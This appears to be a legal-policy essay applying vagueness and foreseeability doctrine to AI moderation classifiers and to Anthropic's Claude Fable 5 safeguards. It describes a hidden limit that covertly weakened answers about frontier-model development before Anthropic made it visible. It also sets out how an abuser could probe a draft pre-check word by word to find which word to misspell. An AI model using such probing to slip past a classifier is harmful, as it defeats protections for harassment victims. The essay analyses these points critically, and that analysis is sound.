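In *Connally v. General Const. Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a penal law fails if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. An Oklahoma law required state contractors to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". A company building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner put the current rate at $3.60, although the commissioner's own survey had found local employers paying anything from $3 to $4.05. Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, with a fine of up to $500 or as much as six months in prison. The Court stopped the state from enforcing the law, because the "current rate" could be any of those amounts and nobody could tell where a "locality" ended. The Court added that loose words can survive if they have a technical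 meaning that the people concerned know, or a settled meaning in the common law.

The vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) covered "common night walkers", "habitual loafers" and people strolling about without a lawful purpose, and carried up to 90 days in jail. Jacksonville police had arrested two white women and two Black men who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". In another case, officers told a man to get out of a car, then charged him with loitering for standing in the driveway. The Supreme Court found that the ordinance gave no fair warning, since it covered harmless behavior such as walking at night when unable to sleep and, read literally, the habits of many golf club members. The Court also found that it let the police arrest almost anyone they disliked the look of.

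Four months later, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court upheld an ordinance that was also loosely worded. About 200 people had demonstrated outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over its treatment of Black students. A court fined one of them, Richard Grayned, $25 for wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Supreme Court called the question close, but reasoned that anyone could measure the disturbance by its effect on normal school activity, and that the ban applied only next to a school, only during lessons and only to deliberate acts. It contrasted this with a Cincinnati ordinance it had struck down the year before, which prohibited groups from behaving in a manner "annoying" to passers-by. A demonstrator or a police officer can see whether lessons have stopped but can't tell whether the next passer-by will be annoyed.

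In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The owner of a shop, Flipside, asked the village attorney which goods this covered. The attorney advised removing everything in one section of the shop, which included water pipes but also key chains and earrings. Flipside sued without first applying for a licence or using the village's procedure for official interpretations. The Court let the ordinance stand. It read "designed" as referring to physical features that the manufacturer had given an object. Under the village's published guidelines, "marketed" depended on how the retailer displayed the goods, for instance by putting pipes next to books about drugs.

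*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) shifted the emphasis from notice to arbitrary enforcement. California required people who loitered or wandered the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification. San Diego police had stopped Edward Lawson, who often walked at night, about fifteen times in less than two years. The Court struck the law down because it did not define adequate identification, which left each officer to decide. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), the Court has treated minimal guidelines for enforcers as the more important part of the doctrine. The Service suggests that a list of acceptable documents might have saved the California law.

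*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Its "residual clause" counted any felony whose conduct presented a serious potential risk of injury. A judge applying the clause had to ignore what the defendant had actually done, imagine how people ordinarily commit that crime, and decide whether that version was risky enough. After trying four times to explain how this should work, the Court voided the clause. In doing so, it rejected the test from *Hoffman Estates*, under which a vague provision was constitutional as long as some conduct clearly fell within it. By the same reasoning, a platform can't show that users have notice of everything its classifier prohibits by pointing to removals that everyone could have predicted, such as those of the forty threats to a named woman.

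### Stakes, speech and intent

In *Hoffman Estates* the U.S. Supreme Court said that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, because a business can be expected to read the rules and ask about them. It also tolerates more in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. It tolerates the least in laws that affect speech because, as it explained in *Grayned*, uncertainty makes people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than a clear boundary would.

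A small calculation shows how far people might steer. Suppose posting a sarcastic reply is worth $b$ to a user, and losing the account would cost $L$. A user who thinks the reply has a probability $p$ of causing that loss will post it only if

$$b > pL, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{L}.$$

If the reply is worth 1 dollar and the account 200, the user stays silent once $p$ passes 0.5 percent. The classifier might remove only one such reply in a thousand, and a user who knew that would post. But a user who can't tell whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 5 percent will probably keep quiet, and the platform will have no record of the lost reply. Lowering the loss $L$ helps as much as lowering $p$. A platform whose users can't predict the classifier can still take down flagged posts, but it should be slow to close accounts because of them.

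An intent requirement can also keep a loosely worded law from being too vague. The Rockford ordinance punished only wilful disturbance, and the Congressional Research Service quotes a court's reasoning that if a law punishes only people who knew their conduct was unlawful, those people cannot have lacked notice. Most intent requirements demand less, however. A defendant usually has to know the facts, such as what was in a package, but not that the law forbids the conduct. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that an intent requirement often does not cure vagueness, because someone can know exactly what they are doing without knowing that vague words cover it.

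A classifier can't establish what a user knew, but a platform can get a similar effect by warning users before it suspends them. It can take down the first flagged post with a warning that identifies the rule, and count only later posts of the same kind towards a suspension. Chicago's law against gang loitering worked similarly. The police had to order people to move on, and only those who disobeyed committed an offence. When the Supreme Court struck down the law in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the dissenting justices argued that the order was itself a warning. Only three justices would have struck it down for lack of notice alone, while six objected that officers had almost unlimited discretion over whom to order away. Warnings would also improve notice on the platform, but they wouldn't settle who decides what the classifier flags.

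### Doubts about the doctrine

Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned whether the Constitution contains a vagueness doctrine. According to *Vagueness as Impossibility*, Thomas argues that the early cases concerned ambiguous statutes, which have two or three possible meanings, and that judges chose the narrower meaning instead of voiding the law. On this view, the modern doctrine lets unelected judges strike down whatever they think goes too far. Justice Neil Gorsuch has defended the doctrine on historical grounds.

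Scholars complain that the vagueness doctrine is itself vague, since the Court has never supplied a test that separates the laws it voids from those it upholds. Clear laws can also give officials too much choice. If a statute plainly forbids something that nearly everyone does, prosecutors still decide whom to charge. *Vagueness as Impossibility* adds that courts uphold vague laws once judges or agencies have interpreted them narrowly, although the doctrine was supposed to stop legislatures from handing lawmaking to them. The same objection applies when a platform's staff write guidelines to clarify a vague ban. The guidelines give users better notice, but the staff have still made the policy.

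The article would replace vagueness with an older principle, stated by the English judge Edward Coke in 1610, that a law cannot demand the impossible. Most statutes the Court has struck down required people to conform either to facts they couldn't know, like Oklahoma's current wage, or to impressions in someone else's mind, like the annoyance of passers-by. Statutes that relied on knowable facts or a community's standards have generally survived. The article admits that the Court's latest vagueness decisions don't fit this pattern. But the distinction between knowable and unknowable facts applies to a classifier more directly than anything in the Court's test.

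### Foreseeability in European law

The European Convention on Human Rights requires, among other things, that any restriction on speech be "prescribed by law". The European Court of Human Rights explained the phrase in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper had prepared an article about the testing of thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while families were still negotiating compensation from the company that sold it. English courts banned the article as contempt of court, an offence that judges had defined case by case. The newspaper argued that the law of contempt was too uncertain for the ban to be "prescribed by law".

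The Court required a law to be adequately accessible and precise enough for a person, if necessary with advice, to foresee the consequences of an act to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances. It did not require absolute certainty, which was unattainable. The Court found that contempt law met both requirements, but it ruled for the newspaper because the ban was not necessary in a democratic society.

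The European test allows for advice, which makes it more realistic than one that assumes every citizen reads the statute book. This is also the part of the test that a classifier has most trouble meeting. A newspaper's lawyer can read the contempt cases and predict roughly what a judge would do. Even a technical adviser can predict a classifier's decisions only by testing it, which requires access that the operator may refuse. A well-connected company may therefore be able to foresee a classifier's decisions when no one else can.

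### A precise offence that nobody can read

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to send any message that scores 0.9 or more on a particular frozen classifier. The statute would be precise, but it would not give fair notice, because someone writing a message couldn't tell whether sending it was a crime.

The result on arbitrary enforcement is more mixed. A frozen model can't act on a personal dislike of the people in a car, as the Jacksonville police apparently could. But in *Grayned* the Court also objected that vague laws leave basic policy choices to whoever enforces them. Under the imaginary statute, the annotators who labelled the training data and the engineer who set the threshold would have made those choices. That is still better than leaving them to a police officer's whim, because the choices would have been made before anyone was accused and would apply to everyone.

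Drink-driving law offers the best precedent for punishing people over a number they can't perceive. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), a driver argued that California's fixed limit was void for vagueness because nobody can feel their own blood alcohol level. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that a person who has drunk a substantial amount knows that they are near the limit. Drivers also know that alcohol raises the number, so they can stay safe by not drinking before they drive. A user of the harassment platform doesn't know what raises the score and can be certain of keeping it low only by not posting, so the ban restricts far more than harassment.

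A serious defense of classifiers is that ordinary law isn't readable in practice either. Very few people have read the criminal code where they live, but they don't need to, because most of it uses words they know and prohibits things they already think are wrong. Journalists, lawyers and trade associations can read the rest for them. In *Papachristou* the Court assumed that poor defendants would not have understood the vagrancy laws even if they had read them, and counted this against the laws.

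Defenders of the classifier can also point out that judges are as hard to inspect as models, since a litigant can't trace a judge's sense of what is "reasonable" to its causes. But judges decide under a text that the litigant can read, and they often publish reasons that the next person can use. The defenders have a much stronger case when they compare the classifier with the platform's reviewers, who have two minutes per post and publish nothing. Users may find such reviewers harder to predict than a model.

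Negligence is the hardest example for critics of classifiers to answer. Legislatures punish negligent driving and unreasonable risk-taking without listing the conduct these terms cover, and courts rarely object. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that the law is full of cases in which a person's fate depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. If a driver can go to prison for misjudging what a jury will consider careless, it seems strange to insist that a user know exactly what a classifier will label abusive.

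Courts accept negligence as a standard because drivers and jurors share the experience of driving, so a driver can estimate the standard of their own community. A classifier might capture such a standard too, since it learns from many people's judgments, but that depends on whose judgments they were. If the annotators share the users' slang and jokes, a user can roughly estimate the standard by asking whether people around them would call a post abuse. Users have no such shared experience to draw on if a contractor hired the annotators in another country.

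### Testing whether users can predict the classifier

The platform can settle this argument by measuring how well users predict the classifier's decisions. It could show 400 past posts, half of which the classifier removed, to volunteers who have read the published rule, and ask which ones it removed. The sample should be evenly split because the classifier removes only 5,000 posts in a million, so a volunteer who answered "allowed" for every post in a random sample would be right about 99.5 percent of the time without understanding the rule.

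The result means little without a comparison. Experienced reviewers should therefore judge the same 400 posts under the written rule, with as much time as they need. Suppose the volunteers correctly predict the reviewers' decision on 340 posts and the classifier's on 300:

$$\frac{340}{400} - \frac{300}{400} = 0.85 - 0.75 = 0.10$$

The volunteers' 15 percent error rate in predicting the reviewers' decisions comes from the ban's ordinary vagueness and the differences of opinion that any standard leaves. The additional ten percentage points measure the notice users lost when the platform gave the job to a classifier. If that difference were close to zero, the unreadable weights would reduce notice very little, and the objection to them would need another basis.

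The platform should repeat the calculation for each language and each large community of users, because an average can hide a failure in one group. The difference might be two points for most people and thirty for speakers of one dialect, who then couldn't foresee what is banned. Volunteers in a study also think harder than someone typing an angry reply, so the test probably overstates how much warning people have.

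Users' behaviour gives some evidence, even without a study, of whether they understand what is prohibited. When people who mean no harm write "unalive" to avoid the word "kill", they are guessing what the classifier will flag instead of thinking about the published rule. Another sign is a high proportion of users who, after a first warning, break the same rule in a different way. They may be defiant, or they may have misunderstood what the warning was for.

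### Publishing the rule and worked examples

Publishing a rule is the easiest way to give notice of it, and EU law already requires this of online services that carry or store users' content. Under Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, their terms must state any restrictions they impose on that content and describe the policies, procedures and tools they use for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be clear, plain and unambiguous, and a service used mainly by minors must explain its restrictions so that minors can understand them. Services must tell users about significant changes to the terms and apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. Very large platforms must also provide a short summary of the terms and publish the terms in the official languages of every member state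 where they operate.

Article 14 requires platforms to describe their enforcement system, but that description may not tell users what the system will remove. The harassment platform could accurately state that it "uses automated tools to detect abusive content", and users still wouldn't know whether a sarcastic reply is allowed. Retraining the classifier can change what is removed without changing the wording of the terms, so a platform might conclude that it has nothing to announce. A regulator could close this gap by asking platforms for the wording of their terms and the effect of each classifier change on a fixed set of posts.

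Users learn more from worked examples than from a definition. The platform might publish forty short posts with the correct decision on each, chosen from cases where users most often guess wrong. "You're an idiot" might be allowed in reply to an argument about football but prohibited when sent to one person every morning for a week. The village guidelines in *Hoffman Estates* similarly explained when pipes needed a licence and when they didn't.

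Published examples misinform users if the classifier disagrees with them, for instance by removing three posts that the platform has listed as acceptable. This can happen because staff choose the forty posts by applying the written rule, and the model may give different answers. Staff can easily detect mismatches by running all forty posts through the live system before publishing them, and again whenever the model or the threshold changes. A mismatch should block the release until somebody has corrected the model or the example. Passing this check proves little about other posts, because engineers can train the model on the forty. The platform should therefore keep a second, unpublished set of similar posts for comparison.

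Users may also generalise from the wrong feature of the examples, much as a classifier does. If four prohibited posts all contain swearing, a user may conclude that the ban is about swearing and send a former partner relentless but polite messages. Pairs of examples that differ in only one respect, like the two football posts, make this mistake less likely.

### Letting users check before they post

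A classifier has one advantage over a statute as a source of notice, which is that anyone can find out its decision in advance, in a fraction of a second. Federal courts in the United States refuse to give advisory opinions, and a driver can't ask a jury beforehand whether overtaking would be negligent. If the platform let users score a draft before publishing it, they could look up whether it was prohibited, and so comply with a ban that nobody can read. Checking every draft once would only double the 1,000 dollars a day that the platform spends on scoring.

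Letting users check a draft before posting has legal precedents. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court tolerated some vagueness in a regulation partly because a business could ask for clarification. US taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service how it will treat a planned transaction, and a private ruling generally binds the Service if the taxpayer described the facts accurately. A pre-check needs the same commitment. If a draft passes and the platform later retrains the model, the platform can remove the post for good reason but should not count it against the user's account.

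A check on a draft post can cover only what the user could have known when writing it, because the context can change later. A post that is harmless when written may become part of a campaign of abuse when two hundred others join in.

A pre-check can also do harm that doesn't appear in removal statistics. Suppose it wrongly warns against 2,000 drafts a day, and 1,500 of the writers give up. Without the check, the platform would have removed 2,000 harmless posts, and some of their writers would have appealed. With it, the platform removes at most 500, and the 1,500 writers who gave up have no removal to appeal. The reported number of mistaken removals falls by at least three quarters, although the classifier is no more accurate. Staff should count abandoned drafts, with users' consent, and have reviewers judge a sample of them.

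Users who get a warning without a reason also learn to adjust their wording until the warning goes away. Someone who replaces an insult with a milder synonym to get a lower score has conformed to the ban, in Tasioulas's sense, but hasn't followed it. The pre-check should therefore show the relevant part of the written rule and leave the user to judge whether it applies.

### How much an operator can keep secret

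The main objection to pre-checks is that they help people evade the ban. An abuser can find the word that matters most in a twenty-word threat with twenty queries, deleting a different word each time and comparing the scores, and then misspell that word and send the threat. If the platform limits each account to five checks a day, the search takes four days, or one day with four accounts. Returning only "allowed" or "not allowed" instead of a score slows the search but does not prevent it.

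Law enforcement can legitimately keep some information secret. A government publishes its speed limits but not the times when police will be watching each road. The Internal Revenue Service publishes tax law but keeps secret the formula it uses to select returns for audit. These secrets don't deny anyone notice, because they affect how officials find violations and not what counts as one. The audit formula doesn't determine what tax a person owes, and an audited taxpayer who paid correctly owes nothing more.

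The same reasoning lets a platform keep its classifier's weights, scores and threshold confidential if the classifier only provides evidence, or applies a norm that people can read and invoke. It doesn't apply if the classifier defines harassment, because the model and threshold are then the content of the ban, and keeping them confidential makes the ban a secret law. An operator who says that disclosure would help people evade the ban concedes that the ban covers something other than a high score. If the score defined harassment, someone who misspelled a threat and scored 0.4, below the threshold, would have complied with the ban, even though they had evaded the written one.

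Even in the evidence and application roles, an operator should disclose whatever evaders can't easily use. The text of the norm and the paired examples help honest users a great deal and give abusers almost no new information. Exact scores mostly help abusers, since an honest user rarely needs to know whether a draft got 0.62 or 0.71. For most bans, a reasonable compromise would be a pre-check that gives an answer without a score, allows a few queries a day and triggers a human review of accounts that submit dozens of near-identical drafts. A pre-check would be a poor choice for child sexual abuse material, because a tool that confirms which images pass would mainly benefit offenders.

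### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

A notice sent when a rule is enforced comes too late to guide that post, but without it a person may not even learn that the rule exists. In June 2026, Anthropic tried enforcing a restriction without such notice and abandoned the attempt within two days.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that looked for requests in several sensitive areas. If a request concerned offensive cybersecurity, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Users got no such notice when a request concerned the development of frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this only in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which says that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".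 Fable would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or use a version with small changes to its training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that objections began within hours. Some critics attacked the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion".

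On June 10 Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible, and the next day it revised its *System Card* (2026) to match. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using its API would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction itself stayed in place, though Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

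*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for the original choice, which was a version of the evasion argument. Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. The company apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some researchers whom the hidden version would have left alone have therefore probably had requests downgraded since.

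Those researchers are still better off than under the hidden version, because a person who sees the notice can rephrase the request, use another company's model or report the mistake. Under the hidden version, a researcher who got a mediocre answer couldn't tell whether Fable had been weakened, had reached the limit of its ability or had misunderstood the question. The 0.03 percent figure understates the harm, because everyone whose work was close to model development had reason to doubt every answer, including the great majority whose requests the classifier never flagged.

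The vagueness doctrine did not apply, because Anthropic is a private company and a weaker answer is not a criminal penalty. Still, the episode shows how little a published rule can achieve alone. Anthropic had published both the ban and a description of its enforcement, so a careful reader of the system card would have known that a limit existed and roughly what it covered, but would never have learned when it applied to them.

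Anthropic has kept the visible notice in later models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* now lists the areas in which Fable's classifiers intervene, with examples, and acknowledges that the safeguards are intentionally broad. It also discloses that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so material that the user never typed can trigger them. No list can solve this problem. Someone might ask for a summary of a downloaded report and have the request downgraded because of a passage on page 60 that they haven't read.

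Advance notice helps people comply only if they control whatever breaks the rule. A user whose request is blocked because of a file or search result resembles the man in Jacksonville whom the police ordered out of a car and then charged with loitering. The user loses much less, but Anthropic does charge for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered, including those they attribute to biology or frontier model development. A notice that identified the file or search result responsible would let the user remove it and try again. Anthropic advises editing the previous message, because the same material can trigger the classifier again while it remains in the conversation.

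The harassment platform has the same problem with users who quote abuse to report it. It can let the model read the quotation as context, but it should penalise these users only for the words they add.

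## Fixing who sets the boundary and how it may change

Somebody has to decide what a classifier learns, how high a score counts as a violation, and when a new version replaces the old one. On the harassment platform, one engineer could make all three decisions in an afternoon without telling anybody. Each decision changes which posts may stay up, just as amending the published ban would.

### Rules made by engineers

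Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, divides the work of large decision systems among agenda setters, who choose the goals; rulemakers, who turn the goals into criteria; and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. Building a classifier is rulemaking, although the people who do it may think of themselves as engineers. A written policy can leave a phrase vague for reviewers to interpret later, but Strandburg calls automated assessment "utterly rule-like". The team must therefore decide in advance which questions the model will answer, which ones people will answer, and how to combine the answers.

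On the platform, the choices might fall like this:

| Choice | What it settles | Who tends to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whether sarcasm between colleagues counts as abuse | A contractor's annotators, post by post |
| Training data | Which kinds of abuse the model can recognise at all | Engineers, who use whatever posts they have stored |
| Threshold | How many harmless posts the platform will remove to catch more abuse | A product manager |
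| Release date | When users become subject to the new boundary | Whoever runs the engineering schedule |

The data can change the norm without anyone intending it. Strandburg's example is a judge who wants to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime if released before trial. The available records may show only arrests, for any crime, so a model trained on them predicts arrests instead of serious crimes. The platform would make a similar mistake if it saved money by using user complaints as its labels, because an organised group could then get a critic's posts removed by reporting them.

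The threshold contains a judgment about whose harm matters more. Suppose that removing a harmless post does harm $R$, that leaving an abusive one up does harm $M$, and that the score $p$ is an accurate probability that the post is abusive. Removing the post then does less expected harm than leaving it up when

$$pM > (1-p)R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+M}.$$

A removal threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed piece of abuse. A manager who lowers it to 0.8, and so removes 2,000 more posts a day, is treating a wrongful removal as only four times as bad. Engineers have no special expertise in weighing harm to speakers against harm to victims. I suspect few organisations ever state the ratio, because they chose the threshold to keep the review queue short.

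A US federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and explain the result. A court can set the rule aside as arbitrary and capricious. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes public rulemaking and individual hearings as making up for each other's limits, since rulemaking allows broad participation and a hearing lets a person argue their own case. Automated systems combine rulemaking with individual decisions, and a person may then get neither protection, because the official at the hearing says that the policy is in the software and nobody consulted the public about it. Tech Policy Press's *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls the result "invisible policymaking" and argues that some design choices may need formal rulemaking.

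An agency could answer that it need not consult anyone about how it uses its staff. That answer is good for a classifier in the evidence role, such as one that picks tax returns for an auditor to read, but weak when the classifier's output decides the case, because the threshold then takes the place of a published rule.

An agency that uses an opaque model must still explain itself. Strandburg concludes that information about a tool's design, function and use can serve many of the purposes that explanation serves in ordinary rulemaking. Nobody can explain each weight, but an agency can say why it chose its labels, what ratio of harms its threshold implies and how the model performed on test cases. Strandburg acknowledges that no metric shows how a model will handle new kinds of cases, and that opaque models make it harder for data scientists and subject specialists to work together. *Machine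 Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, examines how machine learning could complicate judicial review of whether agency rules are arbitrary and capricious.

A private platform has no general duty to hold a public consultation, but it can still record who made each choice in the table, under what authority, for what reason and after consulting whom. The people it consults should include users whom others have harassed and users whose posts it has wrongly removed, because the threshold weighs these two harms against each other. A regulator can quickly check both the record-keeping and the consultation by asking for the record of the last threshold change.

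### Standards adopted "as amended"

Legislatures often borrow technical rules from private bodies. A town may require new wiring to comply with the 2023 edition of the National Electrical Code, which a private association publishes. If it requires compliance with the code "as amended", the association can change the town's law by publishing a new edition. Some American courts have treated this as an unlawful delegation of legislative power. A US federal agency that incorporates a publication into its regulations must get approval for the specific edition, and again for any later edition it wants to adopt.

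A platform that rents its classifier from a vendor is like a town that adopted an electrical code "as amended". The vendor can retrain the model overnight, and the ban then covers different posts. The town is better off, because an electrician can buy the new edition of the code and compare it with the old one, while nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights. Brouwer, Guild and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of the European Security Architecture*, see this happening in public security, where private developers "de facto assume the role of standard setters" because EU institutions use their algorithms and no law regulates self-learning technology. Policy-as-prompt has the same problem, because the vendor may replace the language model that reads the prompt even if the platform leaves the prompt unchanged.

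Abuse changes quickly, so a platform that enforces an outdated standard becomes less safe. The platform can keep its standard current by approving new versions of the classifier often, without adopting each one automatically. Its contract can name a version, require the vendor to keep that version available for a fixed period, and let the platform decide when to move to the next one.

### Air passengers and "pre-determined" criteria

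The EU's highest court has ruled on systems that change their own criteria. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send the booking record of each passenger flying into or out of the EU, called a passenger name record (PNR), to a national Passenger Information Unit. The record can include the seat, luggage weight, payment details and meal requests (Kuşkonmaz, *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, 2023). The unit's computers compare it with databases of wanted people and may also check it against "pre-determined criteria" designed to find people the police don't yet know about. *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Gerards, Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route who bought the ticket at the last moment and paid cash.

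A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the law implementing the directive. The court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), but only by reading it narrowly.

In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the CJEU held that the word "pre-determined" rules out machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and the weight of each one. The court added in paragraph 195 that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the official's check of the match becomes pointless. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy, particularly the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

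The conditions in the next paragraphs apply to the systems the directive allows. The platform's side of the table is an analogy, because the judgment doesn't bind the platform.

| Paragraphs | What the CJEU required | Counterpart on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| 196–197 | No criteria based on race, religion, political opinion, health or similar traits, even indirectly | Staff test whether neutral signals disadvantage one group of users |
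| 198–200 | Criteria that target people open to reasonable suspicion and count exonerating as well as incriminating facts | The model weighs signs that a post is a joke |
| 201 | Regular review and updating, to reduce false positives | Staff review the guidelines and labels on fixed dates |
| 203–209 | A person checks every match under clear, objective criteria and keeps records, and that person's finding takes preference | Reviewers have time to read the thread and power to overrule the score |
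| 210–211 | The passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work, and a court can examine them | Users get an explanation, and an outside body can see the system |
| 212 | Data protection officers and supervisory authorities can inspect the criteria | Auditors get access |

The CJEU had reason to insist on human checks. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024) reports that five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. Under paragraph 210, the passenger need not see the criteria during the administrative stage. Under paragraph 211, the court must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

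### How far the ban on self-learning reaches

Lawyers disagree about whether the judgment bars all machine learning from this kind of screening. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that it does not. On this reading, the judgment objects to systems that change their criteria without human involvement and to systems too opaque for a court to review, but the CJEU left unclear whether either fault alone is enough to bar a system. Agencies could therefore avoid the ban by choosing "the right AI systems", such as ones in which people intervene during the learning. Thönnes had worked on a similar case against the directive, so this reading does not favor the author's own side.

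Kuşkonmaz calls the judgment a "de facto ban" on machine learning that does not guarantee an effective remedy, and doubts that agencies will easily find a system that meets this requirement. The rules a model learns are not pre-determined just because its input features were chosen in advance. A system that looks for unknown patterns also needs new data to stay useful, so its rules keep changing. A mathematical explanation of a model may satisfy a computer scientist but give a passenger no basis for challenging the result. Gerards finds paragraph 194 ambiguous and takes it to permit machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions.

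A frozen classifier satisfies paragraph 194 as worded, because its weights stay fixed until people release a new version. But it is still opaque, and paragraph 195 relies on opacity. A defender could point out that "such technology" in paragraph 195 grammatically refers to the self-learning systems in the paragraph before. The reasoning applies just as well to a frozen neural network, however, because the official still can't find out why it flagged the passenger. Paragraphs 210 and 211 also require an explanation whether or not the system learns. A public authority in the EU would be unwise to assume that freezing an opaque model is enough.

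If the platform retrains the classifier every week on its reviewers' latest decisions and releases the result automatically, people have supplied the labels, but nobody has reviewed the change. Having a manager click a button to approve each release adds human review on paper. Past refusals by the manager are better evidence that review takes place.

Later cases are relevant to the dispute but don't settle it. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found police powers to analyse stored data automatically unconstitutional in both states. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute, Hesse's police used a Palantir algorithm without AI, but the statute was broad enough to allow AI, so the court set its standards on the premise that the police would use it. Such a law should state what kind of system it permits,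 because a court may judge the text and not the software currently in use.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR when the bank relies heavily on it. Banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The platform's reviewers similarly confirm nearly every flag, in under two minutes, so by this reasoning whoever sets the threshold is making the decisions.

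### Whose judgment the output expresses

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but explained that the First Amendment protects a platform when it compiles a feed by its own content standards, because doing so is expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that if people decide to exclude posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them, the Constitution protects their choice even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a large language model determines what is hateful.

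Barrett left the question open, and one justice's concurrence doesn't bind other courts. An owner who approves a tool's overall performance has not decided the disputed cases, and may not know that they were in dispute. One could reply that owners who test a tool, like its results and keep it have adopted those results, as a newspaper's owner adopts an editor's selections, but the editor is a person who chose each article.

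For the harassment platform, the answer may depend on how much its staff wrote. If they wrote twenty pages of guidelines and worked examples and recorded why they drew the line there, the classifier's removals carry out a human policy, apart from its mistakes. Most of the policy comes from the language model's training if the staff wrote only "remove harassment". A platform that wants constitutional protection for its moderation therefore has a self-interested reason to keep the records a regulator would want to see.

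European law has recently attributed an algorithm's output to its operator on a different ground. On 16 June 2026 the CJEU ruled on when online hosts lose their exemption from liability for what users upload. The judgment concerned hosts whose algorithms determine, in the operator's interest, which information reaches people and in what order. According to De Bandt, a Belgian law firm, such a host may count as controlling the information even if nobody there is ever aware of it. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) adds that a host may keep the exemption where the processing is merely technical and helps people find information.

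The CJEU was asking about control and Barrett about expression, so both could be right about the same system. A platform could be liable for what its algorithm does even though it can't identify any human judgment of its own behind the result. That is bad for the platform and worse for its users, who can find out whom to sue but not what anyone at the platform thought the rule was.

### Rewriting the rules behind a biology classifier

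*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic moved a boundary. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon, and honest research can look much like weapons work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated toxic components of snake venom.

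The classifier is based on a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that separates safeguarded content from allowed content. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to exempt harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, meaning work that could serve good or harmful ends. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. The requests it still diverts include some in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic still treats as dual-use.

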